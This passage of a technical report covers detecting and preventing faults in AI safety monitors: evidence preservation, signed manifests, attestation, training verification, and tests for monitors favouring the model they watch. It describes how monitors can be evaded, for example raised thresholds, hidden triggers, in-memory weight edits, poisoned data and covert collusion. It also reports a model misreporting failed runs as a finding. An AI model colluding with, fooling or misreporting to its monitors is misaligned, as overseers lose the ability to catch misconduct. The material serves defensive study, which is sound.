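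**2. Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone tries to repair the suspect monitor, the developer copies the evidence to storage that the people under suspicion can't change. This includes the monitor's weights and wrapper, the training data and its edit history, the random seeds and the access logs. The developer must also stop automatic deletion of traffic logs, because they may contain the only example of the trigger that investigators will get.

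**3. Rebuild.** People who did not build the suspect monitor train a new one on checked data with new random seeds. They then run the category tests and compare the new monitor's verdicts with the suspect monitor's. A cluster of harmful inputs that only the new monitor catches suggests where the fault lies.

**4. Re-score past traffic.** The developer runs a second monitor, one unlikely to share the fault, over stored traffic from the earliest date someone could have introduced the fault. The developer then reviews the exchanges that the second monitor flags but the suspect monitor passed. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, the second monitor flags 0.05% of them, and the suspect monitor had already flagged half of those. Ninety days of traffic would leave 22,500 exchanges to review.

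Reviewers can start with the highest scores and with cases that share an account, a subject or an unusual phrase. For each confirmed miss, they can remove parts of the text and rerun the preserved copy of the suspect monitor on what remains. If the monitor flags the input once a harmless-looking phrase is removed, that phrase may be the trigger, and reviewers can search the logs for others who used it. If the monitor keeps missing reworded requests on the same subject, a category blind spot is more likely.

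## Verifying that the monitor in use is the one that was approved

Rebuilding and testing a monitor helps only if the live service runs the version that passed the tests. Between approval and use, somebody could swap the weights, edit a settings file or switch the service back to an older version. Software companies have cryptographic tools for catching such changes, and most of these tools also work for a monitor.

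### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore check whether 8 gigabytes of weights have changed by comparing two 64-character hashes.

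Somebody who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the recorded hash, so the developer signs the hash by combining it with a secret private key to produce a signature. Anyone may have the matching public key and use it to check the signature. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

### A manifest for one monitor

A manifest lists every file that affects the monitor's decisions, with the hash of each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing the whole list once instead of signing each file separately. With separate signatures, new weights could run with last year's threshold and pass every check, even though nobody had approved the combination.

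This table shows a manifest for an imaginary monitor, with only the start of each hash.

| File | What it determines | Approved hash | Hash in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model scores an input | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Tokenizer | How text becomes tokens | 90ab… | 90ab… |
| Computation graph | Which calculations the model does, and in what order | 3f52… | 3f52… |
| Policy text | What the monitor should flag | d816… | d816… |
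| Instructions | The prompt that goes with each input | 5e07… | 5e07… |
| Threshold setting | The score above which the wrapper flags an input | 2b90… | **e4d7…** |
| Wrapper code | How a score becomes a decision | a63c… | a63c… |

Suppose someone raises the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 after approval. Five harmful requests score 0.55, 0.68, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.96. The approved monitor would flag all of them, but the monitor in use flags only the last. The weights and scores are unchanged, so no scan of the model would reveal the problem.

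If one threshold applies to every subject, raising it weakens the monitor on all of them, which ordinary tests of the live service should reveal. But some wrappers may have a separate threshold for each category. Raising one of those would create a blind spot for that category without changing the model.

The manifest needs a separate entry for the computation graph because *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) showed that someone can add a hidden trigger to a model by editing the graph, without retraining. The manifest also has to fit the particular system. For the two-stage design Anthropic described, it would include the probe, the score at which an exchange goes to the second model, and the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 used to combine the two stages' scores.

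The check should reject extra files as well as changed ones. If somebody loads an extra adapter alongside the approved weights, the monitor's behaviour changes even though every listed file still matches.

### From the end of training to loading

The training system should sign the weights as soon as training ends. CoSAI points out that if the model is first signed at publication, an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. The release team can later add the policy, threshold and wrapper code, and sign the complete manifest.

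A private key that lasts for years is a risk, because anyone who steals it can sign altered models. Sigstore, a free open-source signing system, uses a new key for each signature instead. The training job proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The job then signs the model and deletes the private key.

Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so people can later confirm that the job signed the model while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that the log guards against a rogue insider who tries to release a model under the company's name. The insider's signature would appear in the log, but someone would notice it only by comparing the log with the list of approved releases.

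A company that doesn't want to publish its release dates can keep an internal log. In a simple design, the hash for each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If each log entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, changing an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outside auditor, who could later detect the rewriting.

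**Checking files before loading.** CoSAI recommends checking the files straight after download and again just before the system loads them into memory. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing 8 gigabytes of weights takes 4 seconds. If any hash differs from the approved one, the monitor should not start, and the service should not run without it.

The loading program needs to check a current list of approved versions as well as the signature, because an older version with a known weakness also has a valid signature. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, recommends keeping such a list.

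**Two-person approval.** The developer can require two people to sign a new manifest before the loading program accepts it. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting the process that produces software, gives the example of a contractor at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who changed its code to redirect money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change. An AI agent's approval shouldn't count as one of the two, since the agent may be the attacker.

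Sometimes a person has to change a threshold quickly, for instance when false alarms overwhelm the reviewers. The developer can let one person make the change alone, with the old setting returning after a few hours unless somebody else approves the new one.

### Standards and guidance in 2026

The most relevant standard for a manifest is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of file hashes that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. A developer could put the policy, threshold and wrapper code in the same bundle. OMS works with Sigstore or a company's own keys. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's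 Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them.

OMS writes its list in a format from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software. Such statements can also describe how a file was made. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry gives a release the same signature whether it came from the project's real workflow or from somebody with a stolen token. A statement of origin, however, can name the source code, its exact version and the workflow that built the release, so a checker can reject a release built anywhere else. This check doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the approved workflow.

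SLSA sets levels of protection for that workflow. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November, added rules for writing, reviewing and storing source code. Rules for the build environment and for outside components were still in development.

Companies don't yet apply these standards to models as thoroughly as to other software. A talk at an OpenSSF event in October (OpenSSF, 2026) described AI models as still outside SLSA and in-toto. It listed four gaps: scattered records of a model's history, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline records that somebody could alter unnoticed.

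Government guidance covers the stages before release as well. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to sign the original version of any dataset that affects a model's parameters. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, using signatures that resist quantum computers. The guidance also recommends a signed record of changes that people can add to but not edit, so that no one person can secretly alter the data.

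The signing software can also have flaws. *No, not RSA-2048* describes one that the security company Chainguard found in Sigstore in November 2026. Sigstore accepted a special public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every file. Because of the way Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker who stole a single login token could have kept forging signatures long after the ten-minute certificate expired. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. A developer who uses Sigstore needs to update the software that checks signatures, and can then recheck the models that the old version accepted.

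### Remote attestation

Someone who controls the machine running the monitor could replace the loading check with a program that always reports a match. Remote attestation lets another computer check the software without trusting the machine's administrator. Some processors can hash the software they load and sign the result with a key protected inside the chip. The other computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

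Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a system called Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE. It keeps a model's weights encrypted and releases the key in four steps:

1. The program that will run the model asks a key server for a challenge, a value that it can use only once.
2. The processor signs a report that includes the challenge and a hash of the running program. Where the rules require it, the graphics chip provides evidence too.
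3. The key server checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates, and whether the challenge is fresh. Without the challenge, somebody could reuse an old report.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can read.

OPAQUE designed the system to protect a developer's weights from customers, but the same steps could protect a monitor. The developer would store the monitor's weights encrypted and release the key only to the approved wrapper with the approved threshold, so an altered wrapper could not decrypt them.

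Attestation requires suitable hardware, and someone has to approve a new hash after every legitimate update. A developer also has to test attestation on the machines that will run the monitor. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but its public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. An attacker who extracts a chip's key through a physical attack can also produce signatures that look the same as genuine ones.

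The same approach can cover earlier stages. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines trusted hardware with logs to record each step from training to deployment, and a prototype exists.

### Changes in memory

The monitor runs from a copy of its weights in the computer's memory. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker with enough access to a machine can change a model's parameters in memory while it runs, leaving no lasting change to the system. After such an attack, the stored file still matches the manifest, and an attestation report from when the program started doesn't reveal the change because it was made later.

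The developer can hash the weights in memory at random times and compare the result with a hash recorded just after an approved load. The recorded hash has to come from memory because the loading program may rearrange or round the weights, so they may not match the stored file. The checking program should run where the monitor's administrators can't alter it, ideally inside the protected hardware. Frequent checks take computing time, and an attacker could use altered weights between checks and restore the originals before the next one.

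Restarting the monitor regularly from verified files limits how long a change in memory can last. If the monitor restarts every night, an attacker has to repeat the change every day, which gives the access logs more chances to record it. A restart also destroys evidence, so a developer who suspects tampering should save a copy of the memory first.

### Known-answer queries

A developer can also check the running monitor by comparing its scores with those of the approved monitor. Before release, the developer runs the approved monitor on perhaps 500 inputs and records each score. A tester later sends the same inputs to the live service and compares the scores. These known-answer queries don't have to be harmful, because the tester is looking for any change in the scores, not for harmful inputs the monitor misses.

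If the service returns only a yes or no, the most useful queries score close to the threshold. An input that scores 0.52 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5, but not if someone raises the threshold above 0.52. An input that scores 0.99 would still be flagged at a threshold of 0.9, so it would not reveal even that large a change.

Scores can vary slightly even when nobody has changed the monitor, because computers round as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. A language model does billions of additions, and different chips may do them in different orders, as may the same chip when it handles more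 requests at once. An unaltered monitor might therefore score an input 0.8731 on one machine and 0.8735 on another.

The developer can allow for this by running the approved monitor many times on each type of machine the service uses and measuring how much the scores vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.001. A change that shifts every score by 0.0005 would not stand out on a single query. If the variation is independent from query to query, averaging over 400 queries reduces the standard deviation to 0.00005, which makes the shift easy to detect. The baseline scores should come from the same type of machine as the scores being checked, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference between chips.

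A stricter option is to reserve one machine with fixed software and settings that process inputs the same way each time, so the scores should match exactly. But that machine has to run the copy of the monitor that serves real users, or a match can't verify which monitor the live service is using.

Known-answer queries take few resources to run and work well for detecting a different model or threshold. Like the category tests, they won't reveal a hidden trigger. They should look like ordinary traffic, for the same reason that seeded cases should.

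### Verifying how the monitor was trained

The checks so far compare the running monitor with an approved version. A developer may also want evidence that the approved version came from the declared data and code.

#### Repeating the training

The most direct check is for a second team to repeat the fine-tuning with the same base model, data, code and random seed. If both runs use identical machines and software that always does its calculations in the same order, the two sets of weights can match exactly. A difference means that somebody used other data or code, edited the weights afterwards or made a mistake. The check requires a second fine-tuning run and may require slower software settings.

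On different machines, rounding differences accumulate during training, so the weights no longer match exactly. The second team then has to accept small differences, which could hide a small weight edit. It would therefore need the methods described earlier for comparing weights that differ for legitimate reasons.

Repeating the pretraining of a large base model is too expensive, but a checker can repeat parts of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes hashes of them all. The checker then picks some intervals at random and, for each one, reruns the training from the saved weights to the next saved point. The trainer must publish the hashes before the checker chooses, or an attacker could prepare false records for just those intervals.

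Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and somebody used undeclared data in ten of them. Rerunning 50 takes about 5% of the original training compute and has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the undeclared data is all in one interval, the chance is only 5%.

#### Proof-of-learning and proofs about training data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly as a way for a trainer to prove that it did the work of training a model. The checker reruns the training steps that changed the weights most and accepts small differences from the record. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this tolerance to forge a record with less work than real training takes. Checking the largest steps is also a poor way to find a few poisoned examples, which may have changed the weights only slightly.

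In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test of the training data that takes less compute. A model tends to fit examples better just after training on them, so the checker can test whether each saved checkpoint fits the data that the trainer says it had just used. This can expose a trainer who replaced much of the declared data. It is much less suited to finding 32 undeclared examples among 33,000, because the model did train on all the declared data and should fit it about as well as expected.

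#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data used to prove it. A monitor's operator could use one to show a customer or regulator that a verdict came from running weights with a particular hash on a particular input, without revealing the weights. The proof would also have to cover the wrapper and threshold, because changing either could make the decision wrong even if the score is genuine.

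The main obstacle to proving which model produced a verdict is the time each proof takes. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine could prove about 100 verdicts a day, so a service with a million exchanges could check only a small sample. Attestation is a faster way to tie a verdict to a model, because the approved program can sign each verdict. But Sharif said in a draft internet standard from March 2026 that no production system signed outputs in a way that tied them to a model version and its training data.

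Proving one property of a model can take much less computing than proving its answers. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for adapters that a company gets from an outside supplier. A monitor, such as a probe, that reads a model's internal state x only through a fixed matrix M can't detect anything in x that M turns into zero, and a malicious adapter could exploit this. One such monitor on the small model GPT-2 couldn't detect 640 of the 768 dimensions.

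ServeGuard makes the supplier build the adapter so that the matrix A, through which it reads x, satisfies

A = CM

for some matrix C. Whenever Mx is zero, Ax is zero too, so the adapter can't respond to anything that the monitor can't detect. For example, if M reads only the first two of three numbers, A must ignore the third.

The supplier can prove the equation without revealing A. Producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking it took at most about a third of a second. The proof applies only to the monitor named in advance. It doesn't show whether that monitor's verdicts are right, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the server.

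### The policy people review and the policy used in training

Retraining with the wrong policy would reproduce the wrong monitor. Employees may review the policy in a shared document or on a public web page while the training system reads a separate copy from internal storage. Anyone who can edit that copy can change what the monitor learns without changing what reviewers see.

The simplest remedy is to have only one policy file. Reviewers read and sign the text file that the training system will use, and the company generates the public web page from that file. The program that generates the examples hashes the policy before it starts, stops if the result differs from the signed file's hash, and records the hash in the training log. Many monitors also receive the policy in their instructions at run time, so the wrapper should make the same check.

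Companies that already have separate copies can't just compare hashes, because a different line ending or page number changes the hash even if the rules are the same. Somebody has to compare the texts once, resolve any differences and make one file the master. If, for example, reviewers read the policy in English but the system generates French examples from a French version, someone who knows both languages should approve the French file too.

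Matching hashes show that the program opened the approved policy, but not that it used the policy correctly. The code could skip a section or add a sentence before passing the text to the model that writes the examples. The developer should therefore sign the generation code and the instructions along with the policy, and log the complete text the model receives. A reviewer can then compare the logged text with the approved policy.

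### A valid signature on a poisoned monitor

All of these checks depend on the approved version being sound. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but it can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). The NCSC-NZ guidance also warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication.

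Verifying that the monitor in use is the one that was approved does not reveal a backdoor that was already there at approval. Suppose an employee adds 32 poisoned examples to a monitor's training data in March. The company trains the monitor in April, it passes its tests, and two honest people sign the manifest. In December, every file still matches, the hardware reports that the approved program is running, and the known-answer queries return the recorded scores. A second team that repeats the training with the same data gets the same weights, including the hidden trigger.

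Signing the earlier stages reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If every change to the data carries its author's signature, an attacker has to sign the poisoned examples in their own name or steal a colleague's key. A signature doesn't show that the examples are correctly labelled, so somebody still has to review them.

Once somebody finds a fault, investigators can test the signed April copy on the inputs that the live monitor misses. If the April copy misses them too, the fault was there before release, and investigators can look for its cause in the signed changes to the training data, starting with those from March.

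## Checking whether a monitor favours the model it watches

A monitor can have clean training data, a valid signature and good results in every category, and still miss more misconduct by the model it watches than by other models. Researchers call this collusion, but they use the word for three different situations.

| Kind of collusion | What it requires of the two models | Observed so far? |
|---|---|---|
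| Unintended leniency | The monitor reacts to something familiar in the text or its format. The watched model need not do anything. | Yes, in many models |
| Inherited disposition | The two models share a base model, or one learned from data that the other produced. | Yes, for simple preferences and some blind spots, but not yet in a safety classifier |
| Covert cooperation | Both models have the same aim, and the watched model can send a signal that the monitor recognises. | Only in part: people have planted hidden triggers that could serve as the signal |

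### Models judging their own work

Language models can often recognise their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier work that found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to do this, and that models that were better at it favoured their own text more.

A model may pick its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for this by comparing only answers of equal quality. They collected answers to 100 questions from each of 20 models and had two other models score every answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. For each judge, they measured how often it chose its own answer from an equal pair, then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't involve its own answers.

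More capable models were no fairer, and some of the best judges of quality strongly favoured themselves. Having the judges compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method depends on two scoring models whose scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.66). Human experts agreed with the automatic sorting of deliberately difficult pairs about 80% of the time.

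A model can also be biased against its own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and the differences ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. A developer therefore has to measure a monitor's bias towards related models rather than assume that it is lenient.

Epoch AI, a research group, found this bias when it gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results against what it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding. The November results, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), include models preferring their own output to better human work.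 Poor judgement could explain this as well as favouritism, since a model that can't tell good research from bad will both write bad research and approve of it, but the result for a monitor is the same.

#### The same action in a different place

A monitor usually judges one action instead of choosing between two texts. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on this kind of judgement by keeping the action fixed and changing where it appeared. The baseline put the action in a user's message in a new conversation. The other versions presented it as the model's own work, and the model rated it either in the same reply or when asked in the next turn.

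One experiment used code that researchers could check by running tests. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working code from faulty code with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when it gave the rating in the turn after writing the code, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code. The chance of ranking a faulty piece of code above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively. In another setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when it judged the code in the conversation where it was written instead of in a new one.

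Telling the model who had written the code usually changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. In the coding experiments, the bias was strongest when models judged code they had just written, and it often vanished when another model had written the code. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' transcripts could therefore miss the bias.

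Khullar and colleagues note that giving a monitor the transcript in a new conversation is a fairly easy way to stop it from favouring itself. Their models were very unlikely to be scheming, so this favouritism is not strong evidence that a monitor is scheming.

Sharing a model family with the model it watches may bias a monitor less than sharing a conversation with it. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family.

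### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A monitor can inherit a disposition from another model through training data that appears unrelated to that disposition. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. Although the data never mentioned cats, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

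Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. For example, a model might have just two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for cats is 3a + b, and its output on number problems is a + 2b.

1. Training the teacher to like cats moves its weights to (0.3, 0.1). Its liking for cats rises to 1, and its number output rises to 0.5 as a side effect.
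2. The student starts at (0, 0) and learns to copy the number output. The most direct way to reach 0.5 is to move to (0.1, 0.2).
3. The student's liking for cats is now 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, although it trained only on numbers.

In an unrelated model, the liking for cats might instead be 2a − b. The same training would then leave it at 0.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the models need to share. They used two families of small public models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain when it did.

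| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

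A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but with number data it makes the effect much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. When models do share a base, the size of the effect depends on which base it is. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the effect was larger in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral.

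Using different base models for the teacher and student gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its finished text. Tang and colleagues found that, with this kind of training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and transfer was not consistently stronger in same-model pairs.

#### When a model labels its own monitor's data

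Suppose a developer has model A write and label the training examples for a monitor, fine-tunes the monitor from A's base model, and then uses it to watch A. If A misclassifies what is harmful, an independent model can find the wrong labels by relabelling the data. But subliminal learning might pass A's dispositions to the monitor even if every label is right, and relabelling would not detect this.

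Nobody has shown this in a monitor. Most of these experiments transferred a liking for an animal, which is very different from a tendency to excuse misconduct. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models in the same way. Even yes-or-no labels might transfer a trait, since the reproduction study found that restricting the possible answers in the number task made transfer stronger. The requests and replies that A writes contain far more information than those labels.

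Some evidence suggests that a tool for inspecting models can inherit a blind spot from the model it is built from. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to interpret another model's activations. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation but was worse at detecting that of its own base model.

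It is safest to use a model unrelated to A to write and label the data, and to build the monitor from a different base model from A's. Either change alone should weaken the transfer. The developer should also avoid training the monitor on A's token probabilities, because a different base model may then offer little protection.

### A matched-case test

A developer can measure favouritism by giving the monitor similar misconduct by different models:

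1. **Collect matched pairs.** For each scenario, find one harmful case produced by the watched model and one produced by an unrelated model. People who don't know which is which should confirm that the two are equally serious.
2. **Run the monitor as it runs in service,** with the same format and whatever information it normally receives about the author.
3. **Swap the names.** Attribute each case to the other model and run the monitor again.
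4. **Remove the author's identity.** Delete model names and other identifying details, and present every case in a new conversation.
5. **Paraphrase both cases** with a third model, then check that they are still harmful. For code, this can mean renaming variables and changing the layout.
6. **Compare the miss rates** for the two models at each stage.

Studies conflict on whether model names affect a judge's verdict. Khullar and colleagues found little effect, whereas *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can shift the verdict in either direction. Testing names separately shows whether they affect a particular monitor. The stage of testing at which the monitor's apparent favouritism disappears suggests its cause.

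| Change that closes the gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Swapping or removing names | The monitor reacts to the stated author |
| Using a new conversation | The format implied that the monitor had written the action |
| Paraphrasing | A familiar style, or a signal in the exact wording |
| None of them | Shared views about what is harmful, or one set of cases is harder |

#### A worked example

Suppose the test has 400 scenarios, with one case from each model. The monitor misses 36 of the watched model's cases (9%) and 20 of the other model's (5%). Across all 800 cases, it misses 56, or 7%. The standard test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by its standard error:

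z = (0.09 − 0.05) / √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.22.

If the monitor treated both models alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2.7% of the time. That meets the usual 5% cut-off, but the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. If the developer makes this comparison at all four stages where the monitor runs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 1.25%, which the result does not meet.

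This calculation ignores the matching. Suppose the monitor missed both cases in 12 scenarios. That leaves 24 scenarios in which it missed only the watched model's case and 8 in which it missed only the other model's. McNemar's test gives

χ² = (24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8,

and the exact probability is about 0.7%, which meets even the stricter cut-off. Matching helps most when some scenarios are difficult whichever model produced the case.

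A test of this size can easily fail to detect a real gap. If the true miss rates are 9% and 5%, the unpaired test with 400 cases per model has only about a 60% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 640 cases per model.

The watched model's misconduct may also be subtler, and so harder for any monitor to catch. The developer can check this by running an unrelated monitor on the same cases. If that monitor also misses 9% and 5%, the gap comes from the cases. If it misses both sets equally often, favouritism is more likely. Comparing the two monitors' gaps takes roughly twice as many cases as measuring one gap to the same precision.

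It helps to include harmless cases too. If a monitor gives all of the watched model's work slightly lower harm scores, it will have a higher miss rate and a lower false alarm rate for that model, and a different threshold may correct both. If it lowers the scores only for harmful work, changing the threshold can't restore its ability to tell harmful from harmless work. Khullar and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which self-attribution raised GPT-5's ratings of faulty code more than its ratings of working code.

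### Could a loyal monitor tell which acts to excuse?

Covert cooperation would be harder to detect because the monitor might excuse only a few chosen acts. Suppose an AI agent and its monitor are both secretly loyal to the same company, and the agent weakens a security setting so that the company can get in later. An agent serving a rival, or one that had made a mistake, could take the same action, so some researchers argue that a loyal monitor would need a signal from its ally. If the signal were a phrase that both models had learned to use, the monitor would in practice have a hidden trigger, and the defences against triggers would apply.

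The main counterargument is that a more capable monitor might infer the purpose from context. It may see a whole session, including the agent's reasoning, where the files went and who stood to gain. Two copies of the same model might even work out the same plan without exchanging messages.

How well this would work depends on how often the monitor guesses wrongly. Suppose it normally misses 5% of harmful cases, and also excuses any case it takes to be its ally's work. If it mistakes 5% of unrelated misconduct for its ally's work, its miss rate on an ordinary test rises to almost 10%, which a developer should notice. If it makes that mistake only 0.5% of the time, the miss rate rises to about 5.5%, which is too small an increase to stand out in a test of 1,000 harmful cases. The argument that a loyal monitor needs a signal therefore weakens as monitors get better at inferring intent.

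Current evidence gives the argument some support. Garg found that belonging to the same model family didn't help a judge recognise the character of a story's author, and a hidden loyalty in a coding session should be harder to recognise than a character in a story. But a monitor that could recognise a copy of itself as the author might not need to infer the purpose. It could excuse everything the copy wrote, including misconduct that helped nobody.

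The matched-case test should expose that shortcut, because the monitor would miss far more of the watched model's cases than the other model's. The test would be less reliable against a monitor that could infer purpose, since it might also recognise staged misconduct. Testers should therefore include actions that would really benefit a plausible sponsor, and send some of the staged cases through live traffic.

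## Combining monitors so that one fault does not blind them all

A second monitor that judges the same material reduces the harm from a blind spot that every test missed and from a monitor's leniency towards the model it watches. How much it helps depends on whether the two monitors miss the same inputs.

Suppose each monitor misses a share m of harmful inputs, and the developer acts on a flag from either one. A harmful input gets through only if both miss it. The chance of that is

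m² + r × m(1 − m),

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both monitors miss exactly the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for monitors with different miss rates. If each monitor misses 5%, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of one monitor's misses that the other catches |
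|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

A planted fault can do more damage than r suggests. Suppose two monitors' misses are unrelated, except that both monitors miss everything in one category that makes up 1% of harmful inputs. Together they miss about 1.25% of harmful inputs, five times what they would miss without the shared blind spot, yet r is only 0.16. Anyone who sends harmful requests in that category gets past both monitors every time. If the monitors share a hidden trigger, r can be 0 on a test set that doesn't contain the trigger, even though both monitors miss every input that does.

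The extra monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless inputs and their false alarms are unrelated, 1.99% of harmless inputs will be flagged by at least one. Requiring both to flag an input would cut false alarms to 0.01% but raise the miss rate to 9.75%. Anthropic's two-stage design has some of this weakness because the larger model checks only what the probe sends it, so the probe needs a low threshold.

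### What monitors can share

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts of a system fail together because they depend on the same thing. Monitors can have other dependencies in common besides the model they run on.

| Shared element | Fault that could blind every monitor | Way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Poisoned examples | Separate datasets, or one classifier per part of the data |
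| Base model | Poisoned pretraining text | Base models with different pretraining |
| Evidence | A forged document or an incomplete log | Different records of the same event |
| Wrapper | One altered threshold or routing rule | Separate code and settings |
| Builder | One insider | Another team or supplier |

Evidence is the easiest of these to overlook. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested twelve small language models from four families that decided whether a company should pay an invoice. Each model read one of three sources of evidence. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through one source and fooled only the monitors that read it. Three commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern.

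Zanolini therefore compared counting votes with counting sources. Under the source-counting rule, a payment goes ahead only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two sources between them. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and was equally safe. It failed under one attack, which persuaded so many monitors to refuse correct payments that all the remaining approvals came from monitors that had read the same single source. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment's details with the records solved this for the attacks tested, because such a program can't be persuaded.

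A developer watching a coding agent could give one monitor the agent's transcript and another the operating system's record of files and network connections. Using different methods to read the same evidence can also help. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) combined four kinds of detector on a model's internal states, so that behaviour hidden from one might still show up in another.

### Programs written by different people

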